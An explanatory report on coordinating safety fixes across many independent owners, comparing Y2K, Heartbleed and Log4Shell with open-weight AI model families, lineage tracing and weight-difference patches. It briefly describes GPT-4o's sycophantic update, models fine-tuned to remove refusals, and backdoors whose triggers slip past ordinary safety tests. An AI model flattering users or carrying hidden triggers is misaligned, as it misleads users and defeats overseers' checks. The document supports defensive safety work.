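# Coordinating one fix across hundreds of independent owners without a central authority

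## What it takes to fix one flaw across many owners

When many parties copy the same software or AI model, each copy carries the flaws of the original. Whoever made the original can usually write a fix, but the copies are on other people's machines, and each owner decides alone whether and when to install it. An owner here is whoever controls a copy and alone can alter it, who may not be the copyright holder. Security specialists have dealt with this problem in ordinary software for decades, and developers of AI models that anyone can download now have it too.

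A provider can fix a hosted AI model without coordinating many owners, because the model runs on the provider's own computers and users reach it over the internet. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company responded on the night of Sunday the 27th by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything or even know that something was wrong.

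An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People download it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. If OpenAI found a comparable fault in that model, it could publish a corrected version and take down the old one, but every copy already downloaded would still have the fault.

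According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), once someone downloads a copy of a model, the provider can no longer monitor that copy's use, limit its rate of use, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue it. Hubs such as Hugging Face can still remove a model from their pages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined person can still get a copy that somebody else has stored or posted elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that updates to open-weight models work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, and that nothing guarantees they will. Several of the contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, so this is a developer's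 description of its own position.

Central control can also spread a bad update quickly. OpenAI's tests of the April update had mostly looked good, and the company launched it even though a few expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. Within two days it had reached everyone. People who run a downloaded model receive only the updates they choose, so they can avoid a bad one. Outsiders can also study open weights directly, and may find the flaw or write the fix themselves. But after an open release, no one can make a repair reach every copy or know when it has.

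### How copies of a model multiply

A release begins when a developer uploads a model's weights, files that hold its millions or billions of numbers, to a hub. A downstream developer, anyone who builds on the model, downloads the weights and usually changes them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data to improve it at, say, legal drafting or Swahili. Quantization compresses the model by storing each number less precisely, so it runs on cheaper machines. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works on top of the original ones, and a merge combines the weights of several models into one. Each of these changes produces a derivative, and the model it started from is its base model. The downstream developer can then upload the derivative under a new name, and others can build on it in turn.

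A model's derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and identifies 146 public derivatives of one IBM language model, spanning five generations. Open-source developers contributed many of these without needing IBM's permission. The map does not include copies that companies altered and kept private.

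The maker of an open-weight model has no list of its users. The hub can count downloads but not owners, because one company may download the same file a hundred times, and a single download may end up on a thousand machines. People who get a derivative from a third party never visit the maker's page, and some may not know which model theirs came from. Casper and colleagues point out that modification and redistribution often cross national borders as well.

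### Three cases from ordinary software

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, came from programs that stored years as two digits to save memory, which cost around a dollar per byte in the early 1960s. A program that read "05" as 1905 would miscalculate the length of a loan from 1998 to 2005 by a century. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates the scale at 36 million programs in more than 500 programming languages, plus an unknown number of chips inside equipment such as pipeline controls and medical devices. No single repair existed, so each owner had to find where its own systems handled dates and correct or replace them before 1 January 2000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which helped national coordinators share information, later estimated that private organisations had spent $200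 billion worldwide on the work.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. One feature let a computer check that the machine at the other end was still there by sending a short message, stating its length, and getting the same message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a few bytes, state a much larger number, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL 1.0.1g, released on 7 April 2014, fixed the flaw by adding a check that discards such messages. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. The range is wide because hardly anyone had paid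 attention to the feature before the announcement, and many large sites had installed the fix before the team's scans began.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record what they do. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up information at an address in the text it was recording. If the address pointed to an attacker's server, Log4j could load code from there and run it. An attacker only had to get a line of text into the log, and programs routinely log text that strangers send them. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project, released a repaired version, 2.15.0, on 10 December 2021, and then versions 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1 as researchers found further flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j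 Event* (2022) that developers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages and that hundreds of millions of devices were potentially affected. Like most open-source projects, Apache did not know who used its software or for what.

### The parties

Most of the terms for the people involved come from software security. *Understanding CVD*, a guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure from CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the finder as whoever identifies the flaw. For Log4j, this was a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud. The finder usually reports the flaw to the upstream maintainer, the project or company that made the shared component or model and can write a fix.

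There may be other vendors between the maintainer and the final owner. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016), a draft from an international forum of security response teams, defines a downstream vendor as one that takes an upstream vendor's technology into its own product or service. A company that had built Log4j into a product, for example, had to wait for Apache's fix, add it to the product and issue its own update before its customers could install anything. FIRST also notes that an upstream vendor may not know all the parties downstream of it.

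A coordinator helps these parties exchange information and agree on timing. FIRST defines it as an optional participant that assists, and it has no power to command. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did this kind of work during Log4Shell by keeping a public list of products known to contain the flaw. An intermediary is a party through which many owners' copies pass, such as a hosting company, a software distributor or a model hub. Intermediaries matter because some can change or block copies in bulk.

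CERT/CC calls the owner the deployer. Its guide charts who does what at each stage, and only the deployer has work to do at the deployment stage. Everyone else can write, test, warn and advise, but the risk falls only when the owner installs something. One party may hold several of these roles. In April 2025, OpenAI was both upstream maintainer and owner, which is why its repair took a day.

None of CERT/CC's five named roles covers the people harmed if an owner does nothing, such as a customer whose password leaks from an unrepaired website or someone a stranger depicts with a modified image model. These people cannot install the fix and generally cannot tell that it is missing.

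### Who could give orders

Governments took part in all three cases. For Y2K, the United States had a President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. According to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the council's chair was to oversee federal agencies, but with state and local governments he was to coordinate policy, and with private firms to promote a suitable federal role. In August 1999 the chair, John Koskinen, said the federal government had no authority to force small businesses and governments to fix their systems, according to Government Executive's *Y2K czar says feds can't fix state, local problems* (1999). His staff depended on national associations and industry groups even for figures on progress outside the federal government.

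The International Y2K Cooperation Center, sponsored by the United Nations and funded by the World Bank, worked with coordinators in more than 170 countries. By its own description, it too left the main responsibility with each organisation that ran the systems. During Heartbleed, a Finnish government centre passed one of the two independent reports of the flaw to OpenSSL, but neither could make a website install the fixed version, 1.0.1g. In December 2021, CISA ordered US federal civilian executive agencies to deal with Log4j within two weeks, but it only advised companies, states and everyone abroad.

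These repairs lacked a central authority in the sense that, in each case, someone could command some of the owners but no one could command most of them. A law can increase the number of owners who must comply within one country. But the copies of an open-weight model spread across many countries, so an order from any one country would reach only some of them.

### Six questions that separate the cases

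| | Y2K | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | Open-weight model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fixed date? | Yes, 1 January 2000 | No, but attacks began within a day of the announcement | No, but attacks surged after disclosure | Usually not |
| Can owners tell that they are affected? | Yes, after a long search of their own systems | Mostly, with a quick test | Often not, because Log4j sat inside other products | Only if they know the base model and can test for the flaw |
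| Does one fix fit all? | No | Nearly: one small check in one library | One upgrade in principle, but vendors had to build it into each product | Not reliably, because owners have changed the weights |
| Can outsiders check? | Hardly; they relied on owners' reports | Yes, over the internet | In part; common scans missed buried copies | Only for copies that are public or reachable |
| Who bears the harm? | The owner first, then those who depend on it | The site and its users | The owner, and people whose data it holds | Often people with no link to the owner |
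| Does every owner want the fix? | Broadly yes, once convinced of the danger | Broadly yes | Yes, but upgrading could disrupt operations | No; some want the behaviour that the fix removes |

None of these cases was easy in every respect. Y2K had the firmest deadline, but its repairs varied the most from system to system. Heartbleed is the closest software comes to a convenient case, because the patch was small and any outsider could test whether a server was still vulnerable. Durumeric and colleagues sent servers a malformed message with its length set to zero. Repaired servers ignored it and vulnerable ones answered with random filler, so the team could identify them without reading anyone's private memory. No test this simple worked for Log4j, which was often several layers down in products whose owners had never heard of it.

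In a model family, copies are hard to find, as with Log4j, and the repair is hard to fit to each one, somewhat as with Y2K. An owner who replaces a fine-tuned derivative with the corrected base model loses the fine-tuning, which was the reason for making the derivative. The flaw may also differ between copies. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a derivative may behave worse than its base model without anyone intending it. Unlike the Heartbleed flaw, which a server either had or did not have, a model's flaw may produce a dangerous answer to only one in fifty phrasings of a question, and the owner would have to decide how many such answers count as a flaw.

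Deadlines matter mainly because they put pressure on owners. Heartbleed and Log4Shell had no set deadline, but attacks made the fixes urgent. Durumeric and colleagues recorded the first attempts to exploit Heartbleed less than 24 hours after disclosure. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that five days into Log4Shell, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploit attempts per second. Someone running a model that gives bad medical advice, or that helps a few users do harm, may feel no such pressure.

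The older cases help least with the last question. With Y2K, owners stood to lose if they neglected their own systems, and they also had reason to help each other, since a company that had fixed its systems would still be in trouble if its bank or power supplier failed. By contrast, according to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An owner of one of these models would gladly install a fix for a security hole that let outsiders hijack the application, but would reject one that restored the model's refusals.

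## Finding every affected copy

An owner can't deal with an affected copy until it knows it has one. In December 2021, many organisations could not tell whether they had Log4j, because nobody there had chosen it. It had arrived as an indirect dependency, a component that a program contains only because another of its components uses it.

Suppose a hospital runs an appointment-booking application built on a web framework. The framework uses a library that sends email, and the email library uses Log4j to log what it sends. The application developers' own list of components includes only the framework, because Log4j is three levels down. When Apache publishes a repaired Log4j, nothing at the hospital changes. The email library's maintainers first have to switch to the new version, test it and publish their own release. The framework's maintainers then have to do the same with the new email library,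 and the application's developers with the new framework. The hospital has nothing to install until they have all finished. If the email library has only one maintainer, who has lost interest, the framework's maintainers, the application's developers and the hospital are all left waiting.

Part of the delay arises because Java developers commonly name one exact version of each component they use, according to Google's (2021) survey of the affected packages. The build tool, which assembles the finished program, fetches that version even when a newer one exists. Developers who use npm, the equivalent system for JavaScript, often name a range of acceptable versions instead, so their next build automatically picks up newer releases in that range, including repairs and any new bugs.

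Java developers can bypass the chain because their build tools give priority to a version named nearer the top. The booking application's developers could name the repaired Log4j in their own list instead of waiting for the email library or the framework. Brian Fox, chief technology officer of Sonatype, the company behind the main public repository of Java packages, told Cybersecurity Dive that this works only if the new version is compatible with the way the component in the middle uses it and the developers know that Log4j is there.

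### How far Log4j had spread

That repository is Maven Central, and a team at Google examined every version of every package in it. On 16 December 2021 the team counted 35,863 packages with at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code, more than 8 percent of the total. The average security advisory for Maven Central affects 2 percent of packages, and the median affects less than 0.1 percent. Only about 7,000 of the packages used Log4j directly. In more than 80 percent of cases, Log4j was more than one level down the chain of dependencies. Google found it five levels down in a majority of cases and nine levels down in some.

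The first count was too high because the official record of the flaw initially listed two parts of Log4j, log4j-core and log4j-api. The record's keepers later clarified that only log4j-core had the flaw. Google recounted and put the figure for 19 December at a little over 17,000 packages, or about 4 percent, so roughly half of the packages on the first list did not belong there. The figures on depth come from the first count, so they are only a rough guide to the packages that had the flaw.

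Even the corrected number is a count of packages, not copies. A package may be in a thousand products or in none, and Maven Central does not include programs that companies ship directly to customers. The survey was more useful for deciding where to start. Google published a list of 500 affected packages that many others relied on indirectly, since fixing those would unblock the most people.

Developers could also search their own projects for Log4j. Sonatype (2021) advised anyone who published packages on Maven Central to run a standard Maven tool that lists a project's dependencies, and to look for log4j-core in the output. This finds Log4j at any depth the tool can trace, but it needs the project files, which the hospital in the example doesn't have because it bought a finished application. Many companies did not even have a list of their applications. Fox told Cybersecurity Dive that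 they were "still trying to build their inventory before they start to react", much as Y2K teams had done two decades earlier.

### Lists of products and lists of components

For bought software, somebody had to find out which products contained Log4j and tell the customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Log4j had no comprehensive "customer list", or even a list of the products developers had built it into. On 13 December 2021, four days after the flaw became public, CISA started a list of affected products on GitHub, a site where programmers share and jointly edit files. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, and staff of the Dutch national cyber security centre gave critical help setting it up. Many other researchers then submitted products they had found were affected, and CISA worked with vendors and researchers to catalogue more. Entries included advice on what to do.

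The hospital used the list to find out whether the booking application it had bought contained Log4j, which it could not determine alone. The list covered only products that someone had looked into and reported, so a product's absence from it proved little. It also didn't cover software that the hospital's own staff had written.

Israel's National Cyber Directorate actively searched for affected systems by combining vulnerability scanners with data from internet providers and a comprehensive database of systems and their configurations, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. That database had to exist before the emergency. The Board found more generally that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j.

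A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, is supposed to give every owner that knowledge. If the hospital had an SBOM for each product it ran, it could search for log4j-core and see which versions it had without waiting for a vendor to reply. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported using one to find Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent descriptions of components, missing version numbers and a lack of software that could read the lists automatically. These interviews took place in 2022, so they are weak evidence about how well SBOMs work in 2026 or how many companies use them.

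Wider adoption of SBOMs would not be enough by itself, because an SBOM that lists only direct dependencies would have missed Log4j in more than four-fifths of the packages in Google's first count. SBOMs also help the owner much more than the upstream maintainer. An SBOM shows the hospital what its booking application contains, but it does not show Apache that the hospital uses Log4j.

An equivalent for AI, often called an AI bill of materials, would list the models inside a product along with their base models, adapters and training data. It would help a company that has bought, say, a customer-service product and does not know which model runs it. But a base model is harder to list than Log4j. A copy of log4j-core inside a product is normally still the file that Apache published, so a scanner that reaches it can recognise it. Fine-tuning can change the numbers throughout a model, and quantization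 rewrites them all, so a scanner looking for the original file would find nothing. The list can name the base model only if somebody has recorded it.

The entry for training data would often be blank. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025. If a flaw came from a bad dataset, an owner could not rely on such a list to find the models trained on that dataset.

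### Family trees built from what developers declare

The metadata on Hugging Face is the nearest thing to a public bill of materials for open-weight models. A developer who uploads a derivative can add a tag that names the base model and says how the derivative was made, for example by fine-tuning. The tag is optional and nobody checks it. Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata for all 1.86 million models through Hugging Face's programming interface, then used the tags to link each base model to its derivatives, with each connected group forming a model family.

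Of the 146 public derivatives of IBM's Granite model, only 18 came directly from it, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. The other 128 all descend from two of the five fine-tuned models. Someone at IBM tracing the whole family from the base model would depend heavily on the tags that name Granite as the parent of those two models. If the maker of either one had left the tag blank, the search would have missed everything derived from that model.

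Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links across the whole hub, about one for every ten models. The other models include base models, adapters, quantized versions, merges and models whose makers declared nothing, and the total does not separate these. They found 40,922 chains that ran from a model to its grandchild through fine-tuning alone, and 10,965 that ran one generation further. Many families are broad and shallow, but some models are nearly 40 generations from their base.

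Each extra generation of models adds another tag that somebody has to fill in correctly, much as each extra level of dependency on Log4j added another release to wait for. If nine in ten makers filled in the tag correctly, independently of each other, a search from the base model would find only about 59 percent of the models five generations down (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Model cards, the pages on which developers describe a model and its uses, also provide fewer clues as models are derived from one another. Most models in a family have one, but Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derivatives have cards whose wording shows that software wrote at least part of them. Such a card may still name the right base model, but it is less likely to explain what the developer changed or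 what faults the model has.

Licences are an unreliable second way to trace a model family, because derivatives don't always keep their parent's licence. Of the 320,065 parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues checked, about 15 percent had different licences. Google's Gemma models, for instance, have their own licence, and anyone who passes on a derivative must include a copy of it. When a Gemma derivative did switch, it most often went to Apache 2.0 or MIT, general-purpose licences that don't mention Gemma, so a search for the Gemma licence would miss it.

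Models in the same family have more similar metadata than random pairs, but this similarity doesn't reliably identify a model's parent. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, so a close match may be a sibling rather than the parent.

The trees also leave out some relationships that matter for safety. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and Laufer and colleagues treat each size as a separate base model. For example, they put the versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters in separate families. That is right for tracing weights, because neither version came from the other. But if the developer had trained both on the same faulty data, both could have the same flaw, and a search of one tree would miss any affected models in the other. The developer, who knows what went into each model, would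 have to supply that connection.

### A few models get most of the downloads

By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models, but most of them hardly matter to a search that aims to cover the largest share of use. Longpre and colleagues analyzed the hub's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. They found that about 851,000 models had at least 200 downloads each and together received 97.6 percent of the total.

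An even smaller group of 2,875 models received 49.6 percent of all downloads. The team identified them by taking the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, and many models stayed popular for months. Hugging Face's metadata often lacks details such as what a model derived from, so the team paid trained annotators to look these up for this group instead of relying on the tags. This shows that checking a few thousand models by hand is feasible, and a developer tracing one family would have a much shorter list.

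Such a list should include more than well-known AI companies. Three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. They mostly convert other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently. Longpre and colleagues describe them as a new layer between base-model developers and users. A developer who checked only the downloads of its original files could miss a large share of its model's users.

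Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads a small old model called OPT-125M for its own testing, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To reduce this noise, the team based many of its rankings only on downloads within a year of a model's creation. That is sensible for measuring popularity, but anyone looking for a flaw would have to include the older downloads too, because a company may still be running a model it downloaded three years ago.

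The concentration of use in a few models also helps less when a single copy can do serious harm. If a flaw makes customer-service models give wrong refund advice, finding and fixing the most-used models removes most of the harm. But when a flaw could let a model help someone make a weapon, an obscure derivative with 50 downloads may matter as much as a famous model.

### Working out a parent that nobody declared

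When a tag is missing, it may still be possible to identify the parent from the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes each one only slightly, so the child's weights stay close to the parent's. Models trained separately from different random starting weights don't have this similarity, even if they behave alike.

Comparing weights can help anyone who has all of them work out which models are related. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 small model families and linked the models by the distance between their weights. This recovered every true parent-child link, but it did not show which model was the parent, because distance is the same in both directions. An earlier method, MoTHer, infers the direction from the distribution of each model's weights.

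Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, wanted evidence strong enough for a dispute over who owns a model. Their test needs the weights of the suspected parent and child, the weights from which the parent's own training started, and a set of test inputs. It first builds an artificial third model by arithmetic:

third model = starting weights + parent's weights − child's weights

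The third model is meant to hold what the child lost or changed during fine-tuning. The tester gives the same inputs to all three models. For language models, these were 50 prompts from each of six datasets, with five answers to each prompt. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers, and a small network combines the child's list with the third model's. If the child came from the parent, the combined list should match the parent's, because it covers both what the child kept and what it lost. The tester scores the match and accepts the relationship if the score passes a threshold. The small network has to be trained beforehand on known parent-child pairs.

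On language models from Hugging Face, the test detected 97 percent of true relationships in a Llama 3.1 family and 99 percent in a Qwen2.5 family. It wrongly linked unrelated models in 2 percent and 1 percent of cases, respectively. An older method that compares weights detected about 80 percent of true relationships and wrongly linked unrelated models in 33 and 21 percent of cases. Scores fell with each generation, which helps tell a parent from a grandparent. In image-classification models, parents scored around 0.85, grandparents around 0.55 and great-grandparents around 0.42, while unrelated models were mostly below 0.2.

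The Llama result from Shang and colleagues answers a narrower question than whether a model descends from Llama at all. Meta has not published the values from which it began training Llama 3.1, so the researchers used the finished model as the starting point and tested whether later models descended from particular fine-tuned versions of it. Outsiders cannot run the full test without the original values, which Meta presumably has.

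These error rates are low enough for checking one suspected pair, but not for searching the whole hub. If 50,000 models had the same structure as a flawed base model and 1,000 of them were undeclared descendants, then with the Llama figures the test would find 970 of the descendants and also flag 980 of the 49,000 unrelated models. About half of the models it flagged would be false positives. The search would also be slow, because testing each candidate takes 1,500 answers from the candidate and 1,500 from the artificial third model, or 150 million answers in all. Comparing weights directly needs no answers, so it makes sense to do that first and use the longer test only for doubtful cases.

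Pruning, which compresses a model by removing some of its weights, can weaken the evidence. Shang and colleagues found that pruning 10 percent of the weights barely affected their test on image models. Heavier pruning made relationships between language models much harder to detect, but removing half the weights also made the models much worse, so an owner who wanted to hide a model's origin this way would also damage the model.

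Distillation is a bigger problem. It trains a new model to imitate an old one's behaviour, so the new model inherits no weights and may have a different structure, but it can still inherit the flaw. Shang and colleagues distilled fine-tuned descendants of a 90 percent accurate image classifier into much smaller models, then distilled those back into the original structure to compare them. They recognised 76 percent of the relationships when the small model was 65 percent accurate, but only 36 percent when it was 49 percent accurate. The first result missed about one relationship in four, though the paper calls it almost perfect detection.

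A merge has more than one parent, so it doesn't fit a family tree that gives each model a single parent. Ogawa and colleagues leave merges out for this reason. Shang and colleagues include some in their Qwen family, but the 99 percent figure covers merged, fine-tuned and adapter-based models together. Merges made up only 1.3 percent of 2025 downloads among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined. But a merge can carry a flaw from any of its parents, so a careful search has to follow every branch that leads into it.

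### Inferring a family without the weights

Ogawa and colleagues developed a method for testers who can use a model but cannot download it. It needs a service that returns the probability the model assigns to a given answer to a question. Fine-tuning a model on some examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and the model's descendants keep part of that increase.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths problems, and another then fine-tunes the result on translation. The final model is better than the base model at both tasks, but better than the maths model only at translation. A child should therefore differ from its true parent by one clear gain and nothing else. The method scores each possible parent-child pair by taking the largest gain and subtracting the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. It then picks the family tree with the highest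 total score.

Suppose the maths training produced a gain of 0.8 and the translation training a gain of 0.5. As possible parents of the final model, the base model scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the maths model scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the method correctly picks the maths model. But if the maths gain had been 1.5, the base model would score 1.0 and the method would wrongly pick it. This could easily happen, because the team observed much larger gains on maths than on other tasks.

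In the 25 test families, each with seven or nine models, the method identified the right parent 74 percent of the time when the testers had the actual training examples. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, it was right 56 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time in a family of seven. Ogawa and colleagues regard the second situation as the realistic one for tracing inherited flaws, since searchers rarely have a stranger's training data. The method's advantage there is small, because a simpler method that only compares the models' outputs was right 51 percent of the time. The new method did worst on families built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where it was right 23 percent of the time.

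These tests were also easier than a real search. The testers knew the base model and every fine-tuning task, and they had access to every model in the family. On Hugging Face, an intermediate model may be private or deleted. Testing at scale would also take a lot of work. Laufer and colleagues found that only about 6 percent of models on the site could run without the tester hosting them, so someone would have to download and run the rest. For now, the method is better suited to checking a contractor's claim about one model than to finding a family of models.

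### Copies that no search reaches

All of these methods require a model that the searcher can already download or query. If a company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its own records and runs it on its own servers, outsiders cannot examine it. Nor can they examine a model that someone runs on a laptop. A company can also put a derivative behind its own chatbot under a new name. Outsiders can then query the model, but they cannot use even the method of Ogawa and colleagues unless the service returns probabilities for text they supply.

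Download records come closest to a customer list. Some developers require people to accept conditions or share information about themselves before downloading a model. Longpre and colleagues found that these gated models made up over 3.6 percent of downloads. If the gate collects names, the developer has a list of the people who downloaded the model directly from its page. The list does not show who still has the model or what they did with it.

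Owners have to search for private copies themselves. The upstream developer can help by publishing the exact names of the affected versions, the derivatives it has traced and a test for the flaw. An owner that recorded its base model can then check it against these lists. An owner with no record still has the weights, which outsiders lack, and can compare them directly with those of the few dozen base models they could plausibly have come from.

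## Making a safety fix that works on fine-tuned models

An owner that knows its model came from a flawed base still needs a fix to install. A downloaded model consists of ordinary software and a huge set of learned numbers, and the fix the upstream developer can offer depends on which of these contains the flaw.

### Where the flaw is

Suppose the program that opens model files has a bug that lets a doctored file run code on the owner's machine. The program's maintainers can fix the bug and owners can update, as they did with OpenSSL. That one fix covers every model the program opens, from any family, without changing the weights.

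A faulty prompt template takes a little more work to fix. The template sets how a program formats a conversation before passing it to the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how GGUF, a file format for quantized models, stores the template as text in the same file as the weights, where anyone can change it with ordinary editing tools. The same correction will often work for a whole model family, but each file has its own copy of the template, so somebody has to edit or replace every file.

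Unsafe behaviour in the weights is much harder to repair. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, that advice comes from billions of weights in combination, so there is no single faulty line to correct. Fine-tuning has also changed those weights differently in each derivative. A developer can offer one patch to the whole family of models, but it will work better on some than on others.

The base model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden defect that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Derivatives can inherit the backdoor with the rest of the weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites two methods designed to repair backdoors, Mudjacking and Patcher, but its own patch is meant to restore ordinary refusals. After such a patch, a model could pass every ordinary safety test and still have the backdoor, because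 the tests don't contain the trigger. A developer who knows the trigger would have to give owners a test that includes it along with the fix.

Finally, a model may contain knowledge that its developer wants to remove, such as how to make a weapon. Unlearning methods train a model against examples of the unwanted material, so somebody has to be able to write those examples. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeTune*, a library of repair methods, that unlearning may suppress knowledge without erasing it, and cite work in which hazardous behaviour came back after light fine-tuning. That is a serious weakness in a model family, since downstream developers fine-tune the models they receive. The original developer also can't remove the knowledge for everyone, because each existing derivative has its own copy.

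### Why correcting the base leaves its derivatives as they were

A finished derivative is a separate file from the base model, so its weights don't change if the developer later retrains the base to remove a flaw.

The most direct repair is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model. An owner that did the original fine-tuning may still have the data and settings, and can use a training method that protects safety. This takes hours of training and, as Seth and colleagues point out, requires the fine-tuning data. An owner that downloaded someone else's fine-tuned model usually doesn't have that data.

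Some derivatives are easier to redo. Quantizing a base model requires no training data, so whoever made a quantized copy can repeat the conversion on the corrected base. That would have dealt with 13 of the 18 models that came directly from IBM's Granite. An owner that keeps its fine-tuning in a separate adapter can load the adapter onto the corrected base, but the adapter was trained on the old base, so the owner has to check that the combination still works well.

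The flaw may also have arisen during fine-tuning, in which case correcting the base model would not help. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, on up to five kinds of harmless data: maths, code, general instructions, medicine and law. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused harmful requests less often than before. The drop was hard to predict. Training on code lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3-4B by 0.3 percentage points and that of Llama-3.2-3B by 64.5 points, from 78.1 to 13.6 percent.

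Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model safer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-4B on school maths problems. An automatic judge rated 27.0 percent of the original model's answers to unsafe questions as harmful, compared with 8.5 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers.

Researchers disagree about why harmless training weakens refusals. Some think refusal depends on a small number of directions in the weights, which broad training overwrites. Others have found that changes to safety and changes to ability are harder to separate than this account implies. A small patch can restore refusals without disturbing the owner's work only if the first account is roughly right.

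Most published repair methods aim to restore safety that fine-tuning has removed. Fixing a flaw inherited from the base model is a different problem, so a method's success at restoring lost refusals is only indirect evidence that it would fix such a flaw.

### Adding the fix as a weight difference

The developer can subtract the old base's weights from the corrected base's and publish the result. An owner then adds this weight difference to its own model:

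new derivative = old derivative + g × (fixed base − old base)

The number g sets the strength of the fix. With g = 1 the owner adds the whole difference, and with g = 0.5 the owner adds half of it.

A toy model has only two weights, a and b, and refuses a harmful request when a × b is at least 4. The old base has a = 2 and b = 1, so the product is 2 and it does not refuse. The developer corrects it by raising b to 2. The weight difference is therefore 0 for a and +1 for b. The table shows what happens when three owners add this difference to their models with g = 1.

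| Model | a and b before | a × b before | a and b after | a × b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly fine-tuned derivative | 2.2 and 0.9 | 1.98 | 2.2 and 1.9 | 4.18 |
| Heavily changed derivative | 0.5 and 4 | 2 | 0.5 and 5 | 2.5 |
| Model trained separately | −2 and −1 | 2 | −2 and 0 | 0 |

The lightly fine-tuned model now refuses, and it keeps the changes of +0.2 to a and −0.1 to b from fine-tuning. With g = 0.5, the product would have been only 2.2 × 1.4 = 3.08, too low for the model to refuse.

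The heavily changed model behaved like the old base before the fix, but its weights produce that behaviour differently. Adding 1 to b has little effect because a is now so small, and the owner would need g = 4 to reach the threshold. In a real model, where each weight has many uses, a change that large would probably damage other abilities. The separately trained model also gave 2 at first, but the developer's correction doesn't suit its weights and moves it further from refusing.

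A model with a different architecture raises a more basic problem, because its weights do not pair up with those of the base. If it has 40 layers and the base has 32, the difference contains nothing to add to the extra eight. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which covers moving fine-tuning between model versions, suggests removing layers from the larger model or repeating the smaller one's last block until the layer counts match. The owner would have to do this before applying the fix, and each step could damage the model.

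If a merge averages a derivative of the flawed base with an unrelated model of the same architecture, only half of each weight comes from the flawed parent. Adding half the weight difference (g = 0.5) then gives the same result as repairing that parent before the merge. But many merges combine their parents in different proportions at different layers, and the owner needs to know those proportions to work out the right correction.

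### How well weight differences transfer

With g = 1, adding the fix to a derivative gives the same weights as adding the owner's fine-tuning to the fixed base. Both equal the old derivative plus the fixed base minus the old base. Experiments that move fine-tuning to a newer version of a model therefore test this arithmetic, even if nobody ran them with a safety fix in mind.

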